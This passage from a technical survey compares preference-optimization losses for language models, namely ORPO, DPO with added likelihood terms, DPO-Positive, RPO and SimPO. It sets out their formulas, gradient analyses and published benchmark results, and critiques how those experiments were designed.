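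In their ablation, Hong and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback with each ratio, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the dispreferred responses quickly fell below −4 per token. With the odds ratio, it did so only after the model had begun to overfit. A log-probability of −4 corresponds to $P = 0.018$, where the two ratios are nearly identical, so the difference arises earlier in training. They did not measure output quality in this ablation.

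A larger $\beta$ on the log probability ratio would also make the loss level off sooner, so the odds ratio's advantage could be a matter of scale. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added a $\beta$ to the odds-ratio term and tuned $\beta$ for eight methods. They found no consistent difference between methods based on odds and those based on a ratio to a reference model. But they ran these comparisons after a separate fine-tuning stage, so they did not test the claim about joint training.

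### Comparisons with fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of three sizes on two datasets and used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to compare the outputs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won. The DPO and PPO models started from the fine-tuned model.

| Dataset | Model | Against fine-tuning | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
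| Helpful and Harmless | 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| | 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| | 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| | 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| | 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO clearly beat DPO only at the largest size. The training budgets also differed. Hong and colleagues trained the fine-tuned baseline for one pass through the data, DPO for up to three more, and ORPO for ten, keeping the ORPO checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. They fixed DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1 and trained PPO against a smaller reward model than the one they used to evaluate it.

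The ORPO paper evaluates larger models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The results are raw win rates against GPT-4, so they are not comparable with the length-corrected scores in the section on DPO.

| Base model | Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Fine-tuning | 0.11 |
| | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.78 |
| | ORPO | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | Meta's own chat model, trained with RLHF | 4.96 |
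| | ORPO | 9.44 |
| Mistral (7B) | Zephyr-β (fine-tuning, then DPO) | 10.99 |
| | ORPO | 11.33 |
| | ORPO, cleaned data | 12.20 |

People usually cite the Mistral results. With standard errors of about 1 point, these results show that ORPO matched Zephyr-β, a public chat model, but not that it was better. Matching it was still an achievement, because Zephyr-β had a separate fine-tuning stage on a second dataset, while ORPO used only UltraFeedback.

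The results for the two smaller base models are weaker evidence about DPO. A win rate of 0.78% suggests that something went wrong with the Phi-2 baseline, and Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of the Llama-2 model they fine-tuned and trained with DPO themselves. The problem with the Phi-2 baseline also affects their measurements of diversity. Five responses to the same prompt were more alike from the ORPO version of Phi-2 (an average cosine similarity of 0.89) than from the DPO version (0.80). Cross-entropy may well have concentrated the policy on fewer answers, but some of the variety under DPO could be incoherence.

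### Displacement at a high λ

In the pilot setting, OPT-350M with $\lambda = 1$, ORPO did what its designers intended. The preferred responses gained about as much probability as under plain fine-tuning, and the dispreferred ones lost it. Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback behaved differently:

| λ | Preferred responses | Dispreferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | rise | do not fall, and stay close to the preferred ones |
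| 0.5 | rise | fall |
| 1.0 | fall | fall further |

The last row is likelihood displacement despite a cross-entropy term at full weight, a possibility that Razin and colleagues' theory leaves open.

Despite the displacement, the run with $\lambda = 1$ was better than the run with $\lambda = 0.1$ at humanities, STEM and roleplay on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions in eight categories. It was worse at extraction, maths and reasoning. Hong and colleagues suggest that the larger margin made the policy adapt too closely to the preferred responses in the training set, which helps more with open-ended writing than with questions that have a fixed answer.

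### What the likelihood term holds in place

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) write in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* that ORPO can do without a reference model because its fine-tuning term keeps the policy from moving too far from the dataset's distribution. This is accurate, but the constraint differs from RLHF's KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. ORPO's cross-entropy term pulls the policy away from that point, and it is highest when training begins because the pretrained model rarely generates anything like the preferred responses. A KL penalty to the pretrained model could not replace this term, because it would keep the policy close to a model that does not yet follow instructions.

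Once the policy has learned to write such responses, the term begins to protect that ability against the ranking term, but it doesn't directly protect abilities of the pretrained model that the dataset doesn't cover.

If the cross-entropy term mainly serves to teach the model, a separate fine-tuning stage should make it unnecessary. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages so that the extra stage added no new data. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

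| Starting model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Fine-tuning only | 6.7 |
| Pretrained | ORPO | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuned | Odds-ratio term only | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4 |

Moving the likelihood training into its own stage raised the score by more than 9 points, and keeping the likelihood term after that stage cancelled the gain. The standard errors are below 1 point, and the one-stage runs could make two passes through the data to match the total budget. The fine-tuned model did best at the highest learning rate tried when the likelihood term was kept and at the lowest when it was dropped, so a wider search might have changed the size of the gap but is unlikely to have closed it.

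Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an algebraic reason why the term is redundant. The odds-ratio term expands to

$$L_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l) + \log\bigl[P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\bigr]$$

and so already contains the cross-entropy $-\log P_w$. But the last part largely cancels it when both probabilities are small. If $P_w$ and $P_l$ are equal, $L_{\text{OR}}$ is $\ln 2$ whether they are 0.5 or 0.001, so the odds-ratio term alone cannot replace likelihood training. A related method called ASFT drops the last part, which leaves the likelihood component at full strength. After a fine-tuning stage and without a separate likelihood term, it scored 16.4, well below the 24.1 of the odds-ratio term. The experiments support the conclusion about redundancy better than the algebra does.

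In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 1% to 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, before preference training. Every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score with around 10% of the conversations. With only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the odds-ratio term. A reference model seems to help most when the policy has barely learned the task, though Gorbatovski and colleagues leave the cause open.

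### When the model already knows the task

A reasoning model that only needs to become briefer is an extreme case, because it has almost nothing to learn from its targets except their length. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ORPO, studied this case in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and sampled 16 solutions to each of a set of maths problems. For problems the model always solved, they labelled its shortest solution as preferred and its longest as rejected. They trained the model for 50 steps with each of several losses and tested the results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

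| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 4,223 |
| Fine-tuning only | 91.0 | 3,844 |
| ORPO | 91.2 | 3,137 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 |
| Odds-ratio term only | 91.4 | 2,033 |

Without cross-entropy, the odds-ratio term cut answer length by about half, twice ORPO's reduction. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, fine-tuning alone shortened answers as much as the odds-ratio term did, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while the odds-ratio term raised it by 1.1.

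In their analysis of convergence, they attribute the difference to the likelihood term. Once the preferred response leads by enough, the odds-ratio term is close to zero, and cross-entropy determines how training continues. Based on the gradient table, cross-entropy supplies 93% of the gradient on the preferred response at $P_w = 0.6$, $P_l = 0.2$ and the experiment's $\lambda$ of 0.2. A run of 50 steps is too short to show whether the odds-ratio term alone would damage the model, so the result is more about learning speed than long-term stability.

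### Noisy labels and poor responses

Imitating the preferred response makes sense only if that response is good. Alfano and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, where they could measure the true reward. In one task, a four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one leg. The original controller scored 1,700 on this task and a specially trained one scored 3,900. Each preference pair normally contained one attempt by each controller. In a mixed-quality dataset, each attempt came from a randomly chosen controller, so about a quarter of the pairs compared two poor attempts. In a noisy dataset, some of the preference labels were reversed.

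| Training | Clean data | Mixed quality | 10% of labels wrong | 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 1,953 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |

DPO and IPO had ten passes of fine-tuning followed by two of preference training, while ORPO and CPO kept the likelihood term for all twelve. Keeping it helped only when 30% of the labels were wrong. When a label is wrong, cross-entropy trains the policy to imitate the worse response, whereas a ranking loss also pushes it away from the better one. The likelihood term did harm on mixed-quality data because it trains the policy to imitate the preferred response even when both responses are poor. ORPO's scores stayed close to those of plain fine-tuning throughout, as expected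 of a method that trains mostly through cross-entropy.

A second task is closer to ORPO's intended use because a one-legged robot had to learn to hop from a random starting point. On clean data, ORPO scored 2,022, close to the 2,100 scored by the expert that supplied the good examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, ORPO scored 1,710, while DPO scored 693. On mixed-quality data, ORPO fell to 1,039, only slightly above the weaker of the two controllers (900), while IPO scored 1,606.

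Alfano and colleagues also trained language models on datasets of about 7,000 pairs, with four passes in total for each method. In all three settings, fine-tuning followed by DPO beat ORPO by 8 to 10 points in length-controlled win rate. This agrees with the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, although Alfano and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters separately for each method.

A single training run can also provide this benefit. Alfano and colleagues combined cross-entropy with SimPO's ranking loss and shifted the weight from cross-entropy to the ranking loss during training. The ranking loss had less than 1% of the weight for the first half of the run, 50% three-quarters of the way through, and over 99% at the end. Gemma-7B scored 29.1 and 33.8 on two datasets with this schedule, compared with 26.6 and 28.3 with constant weights.

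## Adding a likelihood term to DPO

CPO and ORPO use a likelihood term instead of a reference model. DPO already has a reference model, but several groups have also added a likelihood term. If the two anchors had the same effect, adding the second would help little.

### The combined loss

The usual form adds cross-entropy on the preferred response, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\bigr) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

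Some versions divide the second term by the length of the response, including the one in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Like any ranking loss, DPO doesn't distinguish log-probabilities of −20 and −25 for the two responses from −60 and −65. A likelihood term summed over tokens makes the loss $40\lambda$ higher for the second pair of values, so lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount now increases the loss. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this increase is 8, compared with an initial DPO loss of 0.69. Normalizing the term by length reduces the increase to 0.027 for a preferred response of 300 tokens.

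The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response with strength $\lambda + \beta s$ and lowers that of the dispreferred one with strength $\beta s$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(m_{\text{ref}} - m_\theta))$. The reference model affects only $s$, while the likelihood term changes the relative size of these two strengths, and therefore the direction of the step on a single pair. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives this as the reason that DPO's $\beta$ cannot replace a likelihood term.

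*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows, by differentiating the loss, that adding the likelihood term leaves the gradient on the dispreferred response unchanged. If penalties on improbable text cause the damage, as the squeezing account holds, the likelihood term counteracts the effect on the preferred response without removing the cause.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) derives the combined loss from a constrained problem, in which the policy minimizes the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of preferred responses above a floor. As in CPO's derivation, a fixed-weight term replaces the constraint, and it still rewards raising this average after the policy has reached the floor.

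### DPO-Positive's one-sided penalty

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), does stop pushing. Its penalty applies only when the preferred response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}} - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

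*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the version with $\lambda = 1$. DPO-Positive needs the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response as a floor, in addition to the margin $m_{\text{ref}}$.

The table compares how strongly three losses push up the probability of the preferred response, with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO-Positive has $\lambda = 1$, and the cross-entropy term is summed over tokens and has a weight of 0.05. The first two columns give the change in each response's log-probability since training began.

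| Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| −10 | −30 | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| −30 | −50 | 0.012 | 0.146 | 0.062 |

The margin has grown by 20 nats in every row, so DPO assigns every row the same loss. Cross-entropy adds the same upward push on the preferred response's log-probability in every row, including the first, where that probability has already risen. DPO-Positive adds no push in the first row and pushes harder the further the probability has fallen.

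Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, it also affects the dispreferred response. In the last row, DPO-Positive pushes that response down with a strength of 0.073, six times DPO's 0.012. The penalty discourages displacement but does not prevent it. The loss can still fall while the preferred response loses probability, provided the dispreferred response's log-probability falls more than $1 + \lambda$ times as much.

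In the earlier example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the ranking loss alone moved nearly all the probability to "Yes". With DPO-Positive and $\lambda = 1$, training stops when "No" has a probability of 0.36, "Never" 0.31 and "Yes" 0.33. If $\lambda$ is above 2.5, the policy doesn't learn anything from the pair.

The difference between the two anchors should matter most when the preferred responses are poor or some labels are wrong. Cross-entropy trains the policy to imitate a bad response for the whole run, while DPO-Positive's penalty only stops that response from becoming much less likely than it was at the start.

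### Iterative training on reasoning problems

The clearest gains from a likelihood term come from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on problems whose answers a program can check. In each round, the current model writes 20 or 30 new solutions to every problem. Solutions with the right answer become preferred responses, and those with a wrong answer become dispreferred ones. The model then trains on these pairs with the combined loss, using a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model.

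The likelihood term is an average over tokens. Pang and colleagues tried weights from 0.25 to 2 for this term and chose 1. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1 on GSM8K. The table gives test accuracy on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
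| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The DPO and first-round rows use the same pairs, and both have a reference model. Adding the likelihood term raised accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, far more than sampling error could explain. The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge is less certain, since each score there has a standard error of about 1 point.

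The gains from the two losses are roughly additive. On GSM8K, fine-tuning alone gained 9.6 points and DPO alone 6.2, a total of 15.8, while the combined loss gained 17.5. On ARC-Challenge, the separate gains of 2.0 and 5.0 sum to the combined gain of 7.0. On MATH, nearly all the improvement came from likelihood training. The likelihood term seems to teach the model to produce correct solutions more often here, in addition to keeping the policy from drifting.

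Fine-tuning first and then running DPO worked much less well than combining the two losses. It scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than fine-tuning alone, even though DPO used the fine-tuned model as its reference. With the combined loss, starting from the fine-tuned model made no difference, and both starting points reached 73.1 on GSM8K. The likelihood term evidently has to be present during preference training, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that fine-tuning beforehand speeds up the fall in probability under DPO.

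Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of the preferred solutions. On GSM8K, it fell under DPO alone, especially after fine-tuning, and rose with the likelihood term. They suggest this may explain the difference in accuracy. It can't be the full explanation, because on MATH the log-probability barely changed under DPO, yet accuracy still didn't improve. Since there was little fall to prevent, a one-sided penalty like DPO-Positive's would probably not have matched cross-entropy on MATH.

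Later rounds brought smaller gains on GSM8K of 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. New samples from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave a score of 74.8, compared with 78.0 after a second round.

### Llama 3

Meta adopted the idea for its Llama 3 models within months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a likelihood term on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2. Meta added the term to keep the model's output in the desired format and to stop the log-probability of preferred responses from falling. The report cites Pang and colleagues for both the method and the second reason.

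Meta also left special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. There was good reason to exclude the end-of-text token, which lost more probability than any other common token in the DPO runs of Liu, Liu and Cohan. If Meta's likelihood term still included these formatting tokens, it was the only part of the loss that trained them directly, which would explain the remark about format.

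### The likelihood term as pessimism about rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the combined loss, which they call regularized preference optimization (RPO). They start from the fact that comparisons leave some rewards undetermined, such as the reward for the unlabelled response C in the earlier example. If the estimated reward for C is too high, a policy optimized against that estimate will produce C too often, a failure known as overoptimization.

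Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Bigl\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x, y) - r(x, y_0)\bigr] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + L_D(r)\Bigr\}$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a fixed baseline distribution, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. $L_D(r)$ is the average logistic loss of the reward $r$ on the comparisons. An imagined adversary picks $r$ to make the policy score poorly relative to the baseline, but $L_D$ penalizes it for contradicting the labels. No label involves C, so the adversary can lower C's reward without increasing $L_D$.

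Three steps turn this game into a training loss:

1. Under conditions on the set of possible rewards, the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. The set has to be compact, and the objective has to behave on it much like a convex function.
2. For a given $r$, the best policy is the KL-constrained optimum from DPO's derivation, $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and the policy's part of the objective equals $\eta\beta \log Z(x)$.
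3. What remains apart from $L_D$ is $\eta\,[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x, y_0)]$. DPO's substitution for the reward turns this into $-\eta\beta \log \pi_r(y_0 \mid x)$ plus a constant.

The result is the DPO loss plus cross-entropy on text from the baseline distribution:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\bigr]$$

The cross-entropy term thus has the same effect as the adversary. Because probabilities sum to one, making the baseline's responses more likely leaves less probability for responses the data don't cover.

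The accompanying theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any competitor $\pi$. Suppose that the true reward belongs to the set under consideration, that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $\eta$ and $\beta$ both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1 + e^R)^2\,(C^2 + 1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

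$J$ is the average true reward, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward set and with $1/\delta$. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage, and it is small if every reward that is accurate on the dataset's comparisons is also accurate when comparing $\pi$ with the baseline.

In the proof, a candidate reward with a typical error of $d$ on the dataset has an error of at most $Cd$ about the competitor. But it also fits the labels worse, by an amount proportional to $d^2$, which the objective divides by $\eta$. The difference $Cd - k d^2/\eta$, for some constant $k$, is at most $C^2\eta/(4k)$, which shrinks with $\eta$. Random noise in the labels adds an error of order $1/(N\eta)$, and setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ makes both terms shrink at the same rate as $N$ grows.

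Most usefully, the result requires the data to cover only the competitor and the baseline, so bad responses can be missing from the dataset entirely. A further result extends the guarantee to new prompts if the training prompts cover them.

However, the bound gives little indication of how large the effect is. With rewards between 0 and 5, 60,000 comparisons and a confidence of 95%, the right-hand side exceeds 90 even if coverage is perfect and the set contains a single reward, while the true gap can't exceed 5. The theorem also concerns the exact optimum of the loss. It doesn't describe the path of gradient descent in a network where responses share parameters, where Razin and colleagues locate the cause of displacement.

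Two practical consequences of the theorem have attracted less attention. The likelihood term's weight is $\eta\beta$, which in the theorem is inversely proportional to the dataset size $N$. The theorem also doesn't favour preferred responses as the baseline. The baseline enters the bound only through coverage, so imitating all the responses in the dataset would have a similar guarantee. Liu and colleagues suggest using either the preferred responses or the initial model's own outputs, and they use the preferred responses in their experiments. That choice is sensible for two reasons outside the theorem. With finite data the policy moves towards the baseline, and DPO already computes the log-probabilities of the preferred responses.

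The likelihood term added to DPO trains the model to imitate preferred responses. It differs from the cross-entropy on pretraining text that some RLHF systems add, which can protect abilities that the preference data don't exercise. Imitating preferred responses protects those abilities only indirectly.

### Smaller gains on chat

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one trained on UltraFeedback and the other on a mixture of about 7,000 pairs. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 and kept DPO's other settings.

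| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 5.09 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| | DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| | RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 7.27 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| | DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| | RPO | 7.92 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO beat DPO in every comparison except AlpacaEval with the Gemma models, where the two tied. Preferred responses also kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. But RPO's gains over DPO were small compared with the gains from DPO. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 chose RPO's responses over DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With so few prompts, both figures are consistent with no difference.

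Yuan and colleagues, who developed HyPO, searched more thoroughly for the best weight and got a similar result. They added cross-entropy on preferred responses to DPO, trained Llama-3-8B with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and found that 0.03 worked best.

| Training | Length-controlled score | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3% |

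The gain of 1.8 points is little more than the standard error of such a score, and the raw win rate didn't change. Yuan and colleagues also chose the weight by its AlpacaEval score, so the gain probably includes some luck from taking the best of five runs. The experiment is a fair test of whether the term improves a well-tuned chat model, but a weaker test of whether it prevents collapse, because the DPO baseline was already stable.

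Falling log-probabilities don't necessarily make a chat model worse. In *AIPO* (2024), both responses in each pair lost probability over several rounds of training with a modified DPO loss, while the model's performance improved. The paper still adds a likelihood term to guard against possible instability from such rapid changes in the output distribution.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports more favourable results for anchoring. Its method, N-DPO, uses length-normalized log-probabilities and adds a regularization term that maintains probability mass. N-DPO did better on AlpacaEval with the term than without it. On seven tests of knowledge and common sense, DPO lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score by 2.8 points, while N-DPO lowered it by 1.0. Length normalization may account for part of that difference.

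### What the weights amount to

The published weights differ widely, with Pang and colleagues using 1 and Yuan and colleagues 0.03, but much of the difference comes from other settings, as with BRIO and RRHF. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the preferred response's log-probability has magnitude $\beta/2$. The table divides the likelihood term's gradient by $\beta/2$, assuming a response of 300 tokens. For Yuan and colleagues, it uses the $\beta$ of 0.01 from their controlled comparison of DPO and HyPO.

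| Source | Weight | β | Ratio if summed | Ratio if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | | 0.067 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.013 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.005β | any | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.02 |

Yuan and colleagues write their likelihood term as a sum, but they almost certainly averaged it over tokens. They observed that at a weight of 0.5 the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training (0.69), so the unweighted term was about 1.4. That value is ordinary for a per-token average, but as a sum it would mean that the model gave each full target answer a probability of about one in four, which is impossible for open-ended text.

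On this reading, the best weight for chat was about a third as strong as the best weight for reasoning, instead of a thirtieth. In both cases, the likelihood term begins as a small correction to DPO. Its share grows during training because DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's weight stays the same. In Pang and colleagues' setting, the two terms push equally hard on a 300-token preferred solution once the margin has grown by about 34 nats.

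Yuan and colleagues tried weights only up to 0.5 so that the likelihood term would not dominate. But equal loss values don't imply equal gradients, and even at a weight of 0.5 the term's initial gradient was only a third the size of DPO's. The cap probably didn't affect their result, since the best weight was well below it.

### Why reasoning and chat may differ

A maths problem has one right answer, so when DPO makes a correct solution less likely, some of the lost probability is likely to go to wrong solutions, and the test score falls. In chat, the lost probability may go to another answer that is just as good, because a prompt has many good answers. Format also matters more in maths, because a program has to find the final answer in the text. On MATH, Pang and colleagues included four worked examples in every prompt so that the model would format its answers properly.

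How much the policy still has to learn from the preferred responses may matter more than the type of task. Llama-2-70B-Chat initially solved just over half of the GSM8K problems, so imitating correct solutions was useful. The reasoning model in the study of shorter answers already solved 92% of its test problems, and there the likelihood term mainly slowed training. Chat models have usually been fine-tuned on many thousands of good conversations before preference training, so they also have less to gain from imitation. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear how their method would perform on general instructions, where no answer is clearly best.

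How much a likelihood term can add also depends on where the pairs come from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that when the preferred responses are fixed and the policy generates the dispreferred ones during training, DPO gives nearly the same results as fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. By the identity from the discussion of RRHF's self-written targets, the dispreferred half of the DPO gradient averages to zero at the start of training, which leaves ordinary likelihood training and makes a separate likelihood term largely redundant.

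A similar argument applies to a problem that the model solves with probability $p$. Let $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over its right and wrong solutions. Then

$$p\,g_{\text{right}} + (1 - p)\,g_{\text{wrong}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{g_{\text{right}}}{1 - p}$$

The left-hand side of the second equation is the direction of DPO's first step, and the right-hand side is the direction of likelihood training on correct solutions. With enough fresh samples, the two methods therefore start in the same direction on each problem. Their directions diverge as the policy changes and the samples become outdated, or because a few samples represent the averages poorly. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on each set of samples, which gave the samples plenty of time to become outdated.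 If the argument is right, the benefit of their likelihood term should shrink when the model generates new solutions more often, which would be easy to test.

### Post-training reports since 2025

Developers of released models have not settled on one approach. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers, writing a critique before each judgement. Its developers used DPO with a likelihood term on the preferred critiques and judgements. They tried weights of 0.5 and 1, chose 1, and report no run without the term. The task resembles Pang and colleagues' problems in that each judgement is right or wrong.

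*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes what appears to be plain DPO for two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The reference model is the frozen fine-tuned model, the log-probabilities are sums over the whole response, and $\beta$ is 0.5, which is high for responses that can run to tens of thousands of tokens. At this $\beta$, a pair's weight halves once its margin has grown by 2.2 nats, compared with 11 nats at the more common $\beta$ of 0.1. Each pair therefore soon has little influence on training, which leaves less opportunity for displacement and may reduce the need for a likelihood term.

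Both versions are easy to try. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows that a setting in TRL can combine the DPO and supervised losses, with a separate weight for each. The example sets both weights to 1, which is 33 times the best value Yuan and colleagues found for chat. Before using either anchor, developers could also try removing the most similar pairs, which worked better than a likelihood term in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

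## SimPO: neither a likelihood term nor a reference model

Like CPO and ORPO, SimPO has no reference model, but it also has no likelihood term. Meng and colleagues still got better scores with it on AlpacaEval 2 than with methods that keep one of the two. SimPO is therefore the main test of whether a preference loss needs an explicit anchor.

### The loss

Write $\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a response's average token log-probability. The loss is

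$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\bar p(y_w) - \bar p(y_l)] - \gamma\bigr)$$

With sums in place of averages and $\gamma = 0$, the SimPO loss would be CPO's loss without its likelihood term. Length normalization stops a difference in length from counting as a difference in quality. With the target margin $\gamma$, the preferred response must lead by more before the pair's influence fades. The gradient pushes up the log-probability of each token in the preferred response with strength $\beta s/|y_w|$ and pushes down that of each token in the dispreferred one with strength $\beta s/|y_l|$, where $s = \sigma(\gamma - \beta[\bar p(y_w) - \bar p(y_l)])$.

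For one Mistral-7B model, the best settings were $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$. With these settings, a pair with equal average log-probabilities has a weight $s$ of 0.83. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the preferred response leads by $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.8 nats per token, which is 240 nats over 300 tokens. Divided by 300 tokens, a $\beta$ of 2 is about 0.007, close to the 0.01 that often suits DPO, so the two losses work on a similar scale.

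Halving the weight again requires another 165 nats. *3D-Properties* (2024) argues from the gradient that the dispreferred response's probability will still fall drastically under SimPO, because $\beta$ is normally much smaller than the number of tokens. Like any ranking loss, SimPO also allows both responses to become improbable.

### Comparison with anchored methods

Meng and colleagues used two kinds of starting model. For the base set-up, they fine-tuned pretrained models on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback's pairs. For the instruct set-up, they took public chat models, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1 point.

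| Training | Anchor | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| CPO | likelihood term | 9.8 | 23.8 | 12.3 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | likelihood term | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | reference model | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | none | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

(For the Llama-3 base model, the paper's main table gives CPO 10.8 and its appendix 12.3, apparently because someone mixed up the rows for CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF. The appendix figures fit CPO's very long outputs better.)

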